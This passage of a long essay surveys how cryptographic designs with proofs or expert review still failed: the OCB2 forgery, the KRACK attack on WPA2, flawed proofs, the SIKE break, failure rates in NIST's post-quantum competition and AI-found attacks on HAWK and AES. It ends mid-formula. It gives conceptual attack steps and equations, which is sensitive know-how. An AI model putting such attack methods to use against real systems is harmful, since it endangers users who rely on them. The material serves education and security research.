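Rogaway proved that if AES is sound, nobody can tell this pair from a collection of random ciphers, with a separate one for each mask. He also proved that OCB2 would be secure if it used such random ciphers. Together, these results seemed to show that OCB2 was secure.

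But the result about XE and XEX requires, among other conditions, that the two never use the same mask. If they share a mask $\Delta$ and receive the same input $X$, XORing their outputs gives $\Delta$, which is supposed to be secret.

An honest sender never breaks this rule, because she uses each nonce only once and the masks within a message all differ, but a forged message can make the receiver break it. The first block of a two-block message goes through XEX with the mask $2L$, and the only block of a one-block message goes through XE, also with the mask $2L$. If Charlie puts the nonce from Alice's two-block message on his own one-block message, Bob has to run XE with the same $2L$ before he can check the tag.

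Rogaway had stated the rule himself, but his paper dealt with the step that violates it in a brief remark about intuition. Minematsu also points out that under the paper's definition of forgery, the game ends when the attacker submits a forged message, so nobody decrypts it. That may have made the violation, which happens during decryption, easier to overlook.

### The forgery

Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, turned the violation into an attack that needs one message from Alice and a few XORs. Her message has two blocks. The first must be $\ell$, and Charlie must know the second. He then sends Bob a one-block message with the same nonce:

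$$C' = C_1 \oplus \ell, \qquad T' = M_2 \oplus C_2$$

Bob decrypts $C'$ and gets

$$M' = C' \oplus E(2L \oplus \ell) = 2L \oplus \ell$$

since the two copies of $E(2L \oplus \ell)$ cancel. Then he computes the tag:

$$E(6L \oplus M') = E(6L \oplus 2L \oplus \ell) = E(4L \oplus \ell) = M_2 \oplus C_2$$

This is the tag that Charlie sent, so Bob always accepts the forgery. The attack works with any block cipher, however strong.

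The forged message is meaningless, but if Charlie can see what Bob decrypted, he learns $L$, the cipher's output for $N$. By repeating the attack with other nonces, he can learn the cipher's output for any block, which lets him forge any message.

In the first report, submitted on 30 October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu said that their attacks did not break the privacy of OCB2. Within three weeks Bertram Poettering had shown that they did, and *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) had shown how to read messages. To read a message, Charlie can first use a few forgeries to find its $L$. He then swaps two of the message's encrypted blocks, adjusts them for their new masks, and sends the result to Bob. Bob accepts it because the tag depends only on the XOR of all the blocks, which hasn't changed. If Charlie can see what Bob decrypted, he can undo the swap and recover the original.

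### How much review OCB2 had

OCB2 had far more expert review than WEP did before 2000. The international standards body ISO adopted OCB2 in 2009. Minematsu lists six outside analyses of the OCB family between 2002 and 2017. Some presented attacks that matched the limits stated in the proofs, some examined what happens when users repeat nonces, and others were attempts to improve the proofs. One analysis, by Aoki and Yasuda in 2013, made claims about OCB2 that the 2018 attack contradicts.

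Inoue and Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes and looking for improvements when they noticed a small gap. They believed the design was sound and tried several times to repair the proof before they found a forgery attack. The flaw had lasted 14 years, although anyone can check the attack in a few lines. This makes OCB2 better evidence than WEP that serious flaws survive expert attention, but nobody recorded how many earlier analysts had read the step with the gap.

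On 9 January 2019, only ten weeks after the first report, the committee in charge of the standard announced a "major weakness" in OCB2 and advised against further use (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2019). ISO/IEC (2020) removed OCB2 from the next edition. Few open-source libraries had included it, and it's hard to tell which commercial products did.

Bernstein (2018) called the OCB2 story "terrifying", even though he noted that Rogaway had already been recommending a successor, OCB3, for years. Neither OCB3 nor the original OCB1 has this flaw. OCB1 also uses XE for the last block, but it calculates that mask differently, so it never matches an XEX mask. OCB3 uses XEX when the last block is full and keeps a separate set of masks for when it isn't. Adding one XOR to OCB2 fixes the flaw by turning the last XE into XEX, and a proof of the kind its designers used then works. But the repaired version can't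 exchange messages with the old one.

OCB3 has since had a smaller problem. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) traces it to an unstated assumption in the security proof. With short nonces, users can lose both secrecy and protection against forgery until they change the key.

### The WPA2 handshake

When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it and the access point already share a secret, which on a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. They use four messages to agree on a new key for the session:

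1. The access point sends a nonce.
2. The laptop replies with a nonce of its own. Each side combines the shared secret with the two nonces to get the session key.
3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
4. The laptop acknowledges this.

After message 3, the laptop installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. As in WEP, it must never use a number twice with the same key.

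If message 4 gets lost in transmission, the access point sends message 3 again, and the laptop reinstalls the same key and resets its packet numbers. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately. He places himself between the laptop and the access point, relays their messages from one radio channel to another, and blocks message 4. When the access point repeats message 3, he passes it on.

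The laptop has already installed the key by then, so it encrypts its second acknowledgement. The attacker roughly knows its contents because the laptop sent the first one unencrypted, so he can work out the keystream, as he could with WEP. The laptop then resets its packet numbers and encrypts its next data packet with the same keystream, so the attacker can read that packet.

A white paper also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the damage depends on the cipher. With the usual AES-based cipher, an attacker can decrypt packets, take over a connection, and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages. With two other ciphers, the attacker can also forge packets directly.

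### What the WPA2 proofs had shown

In July 2016, someone at Vanhoef's doctoral defence asked whether he was sure that WPA2 with AES was secure. Vanhoef (2017) recalls in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* that he said it seemed so, because nobody had attacked it in 14 years and there was a proof. The attack he published the next year started from the question of what happens if a device's code calls the key-installation function twice.

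WPA2 had two proofs. Vanhoef (2017), in slides for an industry meeting, dates the handshake proof to 2005 and explains that it shows the session key stays secret. The other proof covers the encryption of packets. Both proofs still hold. The attacker never learns the session key, and the encryption is secure as long as packet numbers don't repeat. The weakness was in how the handshake and the encryption worked together. The handshake proof doesn't cover when a device installs the key, and the encryption proof assumes that the packet numbers never restart.

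Other researchers later built a formal model in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The model reproduces the attack when the countermeasures are missing, and the researchers proved that some of them are enough to stop it. So formal methods could represent the problem once someone knew to include it, as with dishonest users in the Needham–Schroeder protocol.

### Three ways for a proved design to fail

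OCB2's proof was wrong. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list ten other notable proofs with errors, seven of them from the two most prestigious conferences. By the dates they give, the median time between a proof and the paper that explained its error was seven and a half years. They picked the cases, so the list doesn't give a failure rate, and an error in a proof doesn't always mean that the design is broken. Sometimes the proof can be repaired, or a weaker result is good enough. In other cases the design is broken too, as with XLS, a method for encrypting messages of awkward lengths. Its designers published a proof in 2007, and it was withdrawn after Mridul Nandi showed in 2014 that XLS was completely insecure.

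Some of the errors are easy to follow. One proof concerned a quick way of checking many RSA signatures together. With a common choice of key, the test is whether

$$\Big(\prod s_i\Big)^3 = \prod h(M_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the signature on message $M_i$ and $h$ is a hash function. The proof assumed that the messages were all different, but the definition of security didn't require it. So a forger can take a genuine signature $s$, replace it with $h(M')\,s$, and add three copies of a message $M'$ that nobody signed, each with the signature 1. Both sides of the equation grow by a factor of $h(M')^3$, and the batch passes.

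A proof can also be correct but use a definition of security that omits something attackers can exploit, as with WPA2. This happened twice with TLS. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its method of encryption was secure, but his model omitted the padding that fills up the last block. Two years later, a team showed how to recover parts of a message by sending altered versions and learning, for example from the delay, whether the receiver had rejected the padding or the authentication tag. A new version of TLS made the delays nearly equal. In 2011 researchers proved the new version secure on the assumption that the receiver never reveals why it rejected a message, but in 2013 an attack used the small remaining differences in delay to learn about the padding. The attackers correctly wrote that their results "do not contradict" the proof, but the proof did not protect users from the attack.

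Finally, people may build something different from what the proof describes. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, and both display a six-digit number for their owner to compare. Yehuda Lindell proved in 2009 that this was secure. In his version the six digits depended on both coordinates of each point, but on real devices they depended only on the first. In 2018 Biham and Neumann described an attacker who sits between the devices and changes the second coordinates to zero. The displayed numbers still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with zero as their secret key.

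The line between these last two problems isn't sharp, since one could also say that TLS departed from Krawczyk's model by using padding. But each kind of problem needs a different check. A careful reader can find an error in a proof by reading the proof. She has to ask what a real attacker can see and do to find a bad definition, and she needs the specification or the code to find a departure from the model. Rereading the WPA2 proofs for another decade might have turned up nothing. A proof about an alignment scheme could fail in any of these ways.

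(Koblitz and Menezes also list proofs whose assumptions turned out to be false, though that doesn't make the proofs themselves wrong.)

### The argument over proofs

Koblitz and Menezes blame the errors partly on how cryptographers publish. Authors and reviewers work to conference deadlines, and the proofs usually go in an appendix that reviewers aren't expected to read. A published proof may also discourage others from studying a design, since its security seems settled. Koblitz and Menezes would like cryptographers to stop using the phrase "provable security".

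Koblitz and Menezes, two critics of security proofs, report that defenders Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell and Oded Goldreich believe proofs have been turning cryptography from an art into a science. Katz has also said that rejecting these proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". Koblitz and Menezes agree with him on this, and they accept that proofs rule out some kinds of attack and force designers to be precise.

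In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a proof for HMAC, the authentication method that can still use MD5. Koblitz and Menezes objected that the proof relied on an attacker given a helpful piece of data that exists but that nobody could find in practice. Allowing for such attackers, they calculated that the proof guaranteed security for at most $2^{22}$ messages with MD5, not the $2^{44}$ that Bellare had claimed. Bellare replied that his framework had always included such attackers, and that he had "no idea" anyone unfamiliar with this would read the paper. His reply explains his method, but someone choosing a system still can't rely on the larger number.

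These replies come from a paper by the other side, and the defenders may well have better ones. OCB2 gives them a good argument. Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw because there was a proof to check, and the gap in the proof led them to the attack. In his slides, Minematsu concludes that the quality of proofs matters, but active checking by outsiders matters even more.

### Machine-checked proofs

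A computer can do some of that checking. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies that every step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps, including steps that a tired reviewer might skip. This would probably have caught the error in OCB2, because the proof could not have passed without showing that the mode obeys the rule about masks.

Checking a proof by computer doesn't show that the theorem is the one people wanted. In 2006 a team reported that their software had reconstructed a well-known proof for a simple signature scheme. Koblitz compared the two and found that the software had formalised only the intuitive argument and left out the difficult part of the original, the attacker's interaction with the signer. Another team later achieved a much more impressive result, verifying about 5,000 lines of code for TLS 1.2, but their proof did not cover timing attacks.

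TLS 1.3 (2018) had a machine-checked proof, a separate automated analysis and hand proofs, all covering a mode in which the two sides already share a key. In March 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on that mode in which an attacker sends a client's own messages back to it, so that the client is wrong about whom it is talking to. They traced the problem to gaps in the automated analysis and one of the hand proofs, and warned that automatic tools can go wrong if the model doesn't capture all the assumptions. This is close to what Lowe found in 1995. Someone still has to decide what "Alice is talking to Bob" should mean and check that the formal statement matches that meaning.

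## SIKE and the failure rate of reviewed post-quantum designs

To find out how often reviewed designs fail, we need a group that entered review together, such as the entries in NIST's competition for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. One entry, an encryption method called SIKE, is another famous case. Two researchers broke it in 2022, eleven years after its basic idea appeared.

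NIST started the competition because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve systems that protect most internet traffic. It asked cryptographers for replacements and in 2017 posted 69 complete submissions for anyone to attack. Breaking each one had to be at least as hard as trying every AES-128 key, which NIST put at about $2^{143}$ elementary operations. In January 2019 NIST chose 26 candidates for a second round. In July 2022 it picked four winners and kept four other designs, including SIKE, for further study. The attack on SIKE appeared 25 days later.

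### Two secret walks

SIKE is built on SIDH, a key-agreement protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Like Dual EC, SIDH uses elliptic curves, but its secret is a route from one curve to another. Each step of the route is an *isogeny*, a map between two curves that preserves the addition of points. Short isogenies connect each curve to a few neighbours, forming a huge network in which finding a route between two given curves is thought to be hard.

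Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes the exchange as two walks. Alice and Bob start at the same public curve, and each takes a secret walk and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's published curve, and both arrive at the same place, which gives them their shared key. In SIKEp434, the smallest version still in the competition by 2022, Alice takes 216 steps and Bob takes 137.

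The awkward part is repeating a walk from a different curve, because directions on one curve mean nothing on another. Alice therefore describes her walk with two public points on the starting curve, $P_0$ and $Q_0$. Her secret is a number $k$, and the point $P_0 + kQ_0$ determines every step she takes. If $\varphi$ is Bob's secret isogeny and $E$ the curve he reaches, he publishes

$$E,\quad \varphi(P_0),\quad \varphi(Q_0)$$

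Alice can then compute $\varphi(P_0) + k\varphi(Q_0)$, which is her point mapped to Bob's curve, and start her walk from there. But an eavesdropper also sees where Bob's secret walk sends two known points.

### How the attack tests a guess

In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru recover Bob's walk one step at a time. Most steps have three options, so they need a test to identify the right one. Their test uses two-dimensional surfaces, although the curves in the walk are one-dimensional.

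Any two curves together make a surface called their product. Products are rare among the surfaces that matter here, about 10 in every $p$, where $p$ is the 434-bit prime that all the arithmetic uses. Suppose a guess about Bob's first few steps leads to a curve $E_1$ and leaves $n$ steps to go. The test then has three stages:

1. Choose $m$ so that $c = 2^m - 3^n$ is positive, and build an isogeny of size $c$ from $E_1$ to some other curve $C$.
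2. Start at the product of $C$ and $E$, and use Bob's published points to work out a walk of $m$ steps from surface to surface.
3. See whether the last step lands on a product of two curves.

Ernst Kani proved a theorem in 1997 about when such a walk ends on a product. It implies that if the guess is right, the walk must end on a product, because the sizes of the two isogenies, $3^n$ and $c$, add up to $2^m$. If the guess is wrong, the walk almost never ends on one. The final check is only whether a certain determinant equals zero.

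Building the isogeny in the first stage is easy when $c$ has the form $u^2 + 4v^2$, because SIKE's starting curve has a special symmetry. For example, $2^5 - 3^3 = 5 = 1^2 + 4 \times 1^2$. The attacker has some choice of $m$ and can usually find a suitable $c$.

Bob's walk is one of $3^{137}$ possibilities, a number with 66 digits, but checking it one step at a time takes only a few hundred tests. On one processor core, Castryck and Decru broke SIKEp434 in about 62 minutes and the largest version in under 21 hours. They broke a smaller instance, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in six minutes. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes a version of the attack for the free program SageMath that, within days, cut the time for SIKEp434 from 62 minutes to 10.

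The first attack worked only if the starting curve had a known connection to the special one. Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* credits Damien Robert with removing that condition, which left every version of SIDH broken. SIKE's website now tells people not to use either design. At least one product, a messenger, was already using SIDH. Its developers wrote in a 2022 post on the xx network forum that they were looking for a replacement. The messenger's conventional encryption still protected the messages.

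### Why Kani's theorem took eleven years to arrive

The main tool for the attack, Kani's theorem, was published fourteen years before SIDH. Outside specialists had also analysed SIKE through three rounds of the competition, and Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* lists eight companies and universities behind the scheme.

A year before SIKE was broken, Costello, a member of its team, defended it in *The Case for SIKE*, while admitting to a strong partisan bias. He thought critics who called the underlying problem too new should instead ask how long it had been since anyone improved the best attack. By that measure, the problem was "off to a better start than any other public key problem" he could think of. The best known attack was a general-purpose search for collisions. According to three separate analyses, it was harder to carry out than the designers had first assumed,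 so the team had made SIKE's parameters smaller.

Those analyses measured how much computation an attack would take without using the extra points. Onuki (小貫, 2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, points out that finding a route between two curves with no further information is still hard, even after the 2022 attack. The evidence Costello cited may well have been sound, but it was about a harder problem than the one attackers had to solve to break SIDH.

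Some reviewers suspected that the extra points were a weakness. In slides from 2023, Castryck and Decru list two earlier attacks, one on versions where one party's walk is much longer than the other's and one on users who keep the same key. *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems* (Kutas, 2022) surveyed this line of attack while SIKE was still in the competition. People had also tried to use the points to detect a wrong step, but they knew that the obvious test failed because wrong steps passed it too. None of them had thought of working in a higher dimension.

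According to Quanta Magazine, Decru was trying to extend SIDH to improve another kind of cryptography, and when that failed he wondered whether the method might break SIDH instead. He and Castryck searched the literature, found Kani's paper, and had the attack a day or two after seeing how it applied. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop isogeny-based cryptography and worked on the surfaces in question, told the magazine "shame on me" for not thinking of it. Jonathan Katz, whom Hasnain's *“Quantum-Safe” Crypto Hacked by 10-Year-Old PC* quotes from a news report, suspected that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography.

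A second team, which included Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, found a similar attack at about the same time. Both attacks may have come from one small group of researchers, since *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* notes that Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project. The timing is therefore weaker evidence that other cryptographers were close to the same idea.

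SIKE is better evidence than WEP or the Needham–Schroeder protocol that a flaw can survive a long search by capable people with a reason to look. But if Katz is right, only a few dozen people might have made the connection during the "eleven years of expert review", and most of them were working on other things.

The case also undermines Costello's measure. He lists older problems that became easier to solve in their first ten years. Diffie and Hellman proposed discrete logarithms in 1976, and three years later a faster method made their suggested sizes insecure. The work needed to break McEliece's 1978 encryption system fell by a factor of $2^{11}$ in 1988. Both survived with larger parameters. SIKE lost no security for a decade before it was completely broken. Partial attacks on MD5 had given experts eight years' warning, but a lack of partial attacks may only mean that nobody yet understands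 a design well enough to find one.

### Counting all 69 submissions

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many of the original submissions had a published break by 1 November 2023. He helped to design several of them and is a persistent critic of NIST, so his method matters. He counts a design as broken if the smallest parameters its designers proposed in 2017, excluding toy examples, are publicly known to be easier to break than AES-128. He ignores later repairs and software errors, and treats a design as unbroken if the evidence is unclear. For example, the designers of Kyber, one of NIST's winners, estimated that breaking a later version of its smallest size would take between $2^{135}$ and $2^{165}$ operations. That range includes the required $2^{143}$, and Bernstein counts Kyber as unbroken.

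He compares three groups. The last column below is stricter and counts only the attacks in his tables that somebody demonstrated or that need almost no computation.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Known failure rate | Broken in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions of 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% | 20 (29%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% | 6 (12.5%) |
| Selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% | 4 (14%) |

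(NIST's 26 candidates become 28 because some were mergers of several submissions, which Bernstein counts separately. He leaves out two that NIST had chosen in a new form after attacks on their ancestors.)

The 33 breaks vary widely in severity, and none needed a quantum computer. An attack on WalnutDSA could forge signatures in under a second. An attack on Rainbow, which had reached the third round, found the secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. EMBLEM may have missed its security target by a factor of only $2^7$, since Bernstein's highest estimate is that attacking it would take about $2^{136}$ operations. For readers who care only about attacks that a criminal could run, the last column is the relevant one, and its rate for designs that had survived a year of public attack is still one in eight.

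### Why selection by experts didn't lower the rate

The failure rate drops from 48% to 25% simply because the second group leaves out the designs that researchers had already broken. NIST's own selection did not lower the rate further. NIST kept 10 of the 12 designs that later failed and only 18 of the other 36.

Bernstein compares this with picking 28 designs at random. He calculates a chance below 1% that at least 10 of the 28 would fail with no more than 12 failures in the whole group. That overstates the case, because the low figure partly reflects how unlikely a total of 12 or fewer is. Given 12 failures, a random pick of 28 would include at least 10 of them about 4% of the time.

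The failures also weren't independent, as Bernstein warns. One paper broke four of the selected designs, all built on the same kind of code, and another broke two versions of a single scheme, so the 10 failures came from six attacks. Counting each merged candidate once leaves 7 failures among 24 selected designs and 2 among the 20 that NIST dropped. Chance would produce an imbalance like that about 12% of the time. These results don't clearly show that NIST chose worse than chance, but nothing here suggests that it chose better.

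That may not be surprising. By January 2019 the designs with visible flaws were gone, and NIST had to guess which of the rest had flaws that nobody had seen. Bernstein suspects that NIST also favoured fast designs and that these tend to be weaker, though he hasn't tested either idea. NIST said it wanted to keep a diverse set, too. That is a sensible precaution against one discovery breaking everything, but it means keeping unusual designs that fewer people know how to attack. SIKE and Rainbow both relied on different mathematics from most of their rivals.

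Alternatively, the selected designs may have been no weaker but received more attention. If so, some of the 20 that NIST dropped have undiscovered flaws. Six more breaks among those 20, and no new ones among the selected designs, would reverse the ranking. But several dropped designs closely resembled selected ones, so attacks on one would often have applied to the other.

We can't settle the matter yet from NIST's later choices. Any committee that avoids designs already known to be broken has a perfect record on the day it chooses, and NIST made too few later choices for us to learn much from one failure, even SIKE's.

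### A yearly risk, and reasons to doubt it

A quarter of the round-1 survivors broke over roughly the next five years. If every design had the same chance $h$ of breaking each year, then

$$(1-h)^5 = 0.75, \qquad h = 1 - 0.75^{1/5} \approx 0.056$$

which is a risk of about 6% a year. The time by which half of them would be broken is

$$t = \frac{5 \ln 2}{\ln(4/3)} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

This is a convenient summary of the data but a poor forecast. The risk was clearly not constant earlier. In round 1, which lasted a little over a year, researchers broke 21 of the 69 designs, or 30%. At that pace, only about ten of the 48 survivors would have remained unbroken in November 2023, but 36 did. NIST's earlier competition, which chose AES, started similarly. Bernstein estimates that about a third of its 15 entries were broken within twelve months.

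We'd expect the risk to fall if some designs are flawed and others are sound, since the worst ones break first. Suppose only 16 of the 48 survivors had a flaw. If 12 of those were broken in five years, each flawed design would have had a risk of about 24% a year, the others would have had none, and only four breaks would be left. A constant risk of 6% a year for every design would fit the same five years of data equally well, but about 33 of the 48 would be broken after twenty years.

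The risk could also rise suddenly. Of the 28 designs that NIST selected, 12 depend on lattices, so one large advance in lattice attacks could break several of them at once. These attacks improved every year from 2018 to 2023. The effort spent looking for attacks also changes, because specialists join during a competition and leave afterward, and AI systems that search for attacks may add far more effort.

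Daniel Brown has proposed a model in which every design eventually breaks, each at its own rate. Bernstein objects that no result could count against the model, because a broken design confirms it and an unbroken one can be explained by saying that not enough time has passed.

### Famous cases and flaws not yet found

Of the 33 designs with known breaks, 21 were broken within about a year of the start of the competition, some before the end of 2017, so the median broken submission lasted about a year or less under public review. The famous cases in cryptography lasted much longer: 17 years for the Needham–Schroeder protocol, 14 for OCB2, 13 for MD5 and 11 for SIDH. An attack recovered Edon-K's secret in less than a minute, and hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it, because people remember the designs that lasted.

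This selection bias makes flaws look more durable than they are. Flaws that nobody has found yet have the opposite effect, which statisticians call censoring. If ten flawed designs were published on the same day and their flaws took one year, two years, and so on up to ten years to find, the true average would be 5.5 years. Someone who counted after five years would see only the first five flaws and get an average of three years. Someone who waited for all ten but wrote about only the three most striking, which took eight, nine and ten years, would get an average of nine.

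Bernstein counted every submission on NIST's list, so his figures avoid most of the first problem, but they still have the second. His count stops less than six years after the competition began, so it can't include flaws that take longer than that to find. It also measures time from the start of the competition, which is the wrong date for some designs. SIDH had already been public for six years by then. The failure rates are minimums, because some of the 36 designs with no known break may be as breakable as SIKE was in June 2022.

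### RSA and AES

Some designs do last. AES dates from 1998, and no published attack on the full cipher is much faster than trying every key. RSA has been in use since the late 1970s, and a properly chosen RSA key is still safe from ordinary computers.

RSA would nevertheless have failed Bernstein's test. Costello recalls that RSA's inventors suggested numbers of about 664 bits as a margin of safety against future developments. Better factoring methods followed within a decade, and one of them eventually factored a 768-bit number. People kept using RSA with longer numbers. Some of Bernstein's 33 failures might likewise survive in a larger or repaired version. The signature scheme Picnic survived when its designers changed it to avoid an attack, but no such repair worked for SIKE.

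We can't estimate the odds from two successes, just as we can't from two failures. We know about RSA and AES because they survived, and many weaker designs from the same years have disappeared. RSA and AES do show that a design can survive decades of attack, which would be unlikely if the risk of a break were a constant 6% a year. At that rate, a design would have about a 20% chance of lasting 28 years, as AES has, and about a 6% chance of lasting 48, as RSA has.

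### How long software flaws last

Software offers much larger samples, though its flaws are of a different kind. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report, Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 exploits for software flaws that their owners had kept secret. A flaw stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the exploit's owner found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical collection within a year.

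RAND's figure is very close to the 6% for post-quantum designs, but probably by coincidence. It is the chance that someone finds a flaw known to exist, while the 6% is the chance that a design breaks, averaged over designs that may have no flaw. If only some of the designs are flawed, their flaws are being found faster than the flaws RAND studied.

Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the time from a mistake to its repair in large open-source projects. The average was about four years, ranging from around two in the Chromium browser to around seven in OpenSSL, the encryption library. The lifetimes roughly fit a constant yearly chance of being fixed, so that assumption may suit software better than it suits cryptographic designs. But this sample, too, contains only flaws that somebody found and fixed.

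A large program always has more flaws, and programmers add new ones as they fix old ones. A cryptographic design stays the same, and one flaw can be enough to end its use. Software averages are therefore a rough guide to how long a mistake can go unnoticed in public, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a particular design is to contain one.

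## Flaws that AI systems found in 2026

Two people broke SIKE by connecting it to an old theorem, and in 2026 AI systems began to make such connections too. In July the AI company Anthropic published two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, one on the signature scheme HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES. In November it published four papers on lattices, the grids of points that several new encryption standards depend on.

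### HAWK

NIST called for more quantum-resistant signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK was one of the candidates. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. That means nobody had published a serious attack, though few people may have tried to find one.

To find a HAWK private key, an attacker has to recognise a simple lattice in disguise. The corners of the squares on graph paper are a two-dimensional example. From any corner you can reach all the others by taking steps of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but steps of $u=(2,1)$ and $v=(1,1)$ work equally well. Suppose the public key gives only the squared lengths of $u$ and $v$, which are 5 and 2, and their dot product, which is 3. The squared length of $xu+yv$ is then

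$$5x^2 + 6xy + 2y^2$$

and the attacker needs whole numbers that make this equal to 1, such as $x=1$ and $y=-1$. The step $u-v$ is a side of one of the squares. This is easy on graph paper, but HAWK's lattices have hundreds of dimensions, where the known methods take exponential time.

A symmetry of the lattice can shorten the search. If you reflect the graph paper in a horizontal grid line, every corner lands on a corner. The reflection turns $u$ into $3u-4v$ and $v$ into $2u-3v$. Someone who knew those formulas could solve for the steps that the reflection leaves unchanged and get $u-v$ without searching.

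Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a symmetry of the right kind could attack HAWK, but left open whether this was possible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos found such a symmetry. Unlike the reflection, it doesn't reveal the key immediately, but it makes the search much faster. For HAWK-256, a small challenge version, the estimated work needed to recover the key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, though on these figures the exponent fell by about 40%.

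The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. Several copies of Mythos read the literature, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Mythos. Outsiders can run the attack, but they can't check how much help the model had.

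Matthew Green, who criticised Dual EC in 2013, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else. SIKE was also broken with existing mathematics, though few people knew the theorem involved. A program that can read a whole literature in a few hours should be particularly good at finding flaws like these.

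Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and published it on 28 July. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours later. The newsletter dates HAWK's exposure to attack from 2022, so the flaw took about four years to find. Nobody was using HAWK yet, which made withdrawal easy. Larger keys would have restored the lost security, but doubling the key size would have removed most of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

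The attack doesn't work on other lattice schemes, including the related signature scheme Falcon. HAWK's full-sized keys are still impractical to break, but they provide less security than the designers estimated. Bernstein counted that kind of failure as a break in his tally of the earlier competition.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has, as they did with MD4. Mythos improved the best attack of one type on the seven-round version.

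Attacks of this type save time by storing a large table of intermediate results. The attacker computes a value from the encrypted data and looks it up in the table. In the previous version, the attacker had to try 256 possibilities at one stage and look up each one. Mythos found a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. A simpler example is a list such as 3, 7, 12 to which somebody has added an unknown number. Instead of trying every number, you could compare the gaps, 4 and 5, which don't change.

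The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before. It is still nowhere near practical. According to Cryptography Engineering, it requires $2^{89}$ operations, and the attacker must first persuade the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice. Green calls the attack a modest improvement on one from 2013 and isn't sure the speedup would remain if someone worked out every detail.

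The model didn't try at first, and its early runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need prompting to try them, and later told it to look for hard results instead of easy ones. A cipher's reputation can discourage both models and human reviewers from looking for flaws. The Berkeley group made the same kind of judgement about RC4 shortly before Fluhrer and colleagues published their attack.

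The idea took about a week to find, but two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Anthropic notes that they weren't cryptographers and had to learn the subject as they went, so specialists might have been quicker. But even specialists would have had to follow the argument, because nobody can perform the $2^{89}$ operations needed to run the attack. By contrast, anyone can test the HAWK attack in a few hours by checking whether the program recovers the key of the challenge version.

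Anthropic also describes an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. It needs fewer than $2^{30}$ pairs of messages, compared with $2^{98}$ for the best published attack, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Another practical attack recovers the key of the cipher Serpent when it is cut from 32 rounds to six. On three better-known targets, including the hash function SHA-1, the gains were less than tenfold.

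### The lattice papers of November 2026

The November papers matter more because they concern standards in use. ML-KEM, the standard version of Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

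ML-KEM hides a secret list of numbers in a set of linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. School algebra would recover the list if the answers were exact, but the small errors turn the task into *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. LWE is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a lattice.

A table of random coefficients would make the public key very large, so ML-KEM builds its table from blocks with a pattern. A block of size four looks like this:

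$$
\begin{pmatrix} a & -d & -c & -b\\ b & a & -d & -c\\ c & b & a & -d\\ d & c & b & a \end{pmatrix}
$$

The first column of each block determines the rest, so ML-KEM's blocks, which have size $n=256$, each need 256 numbers instead of 65,536. Lattices built this way are called *structured*. The structure is safe only if it doesn't help an attacker, and until 2026 it apparently didn't. According to Kyber's official security analysis, quoted by the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the best known attacks didn't use it.

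Anthropic's new algorithm, which an unreleased Claude model found, does use the pattern. It needs a quantum computer, and its running time is roughly

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

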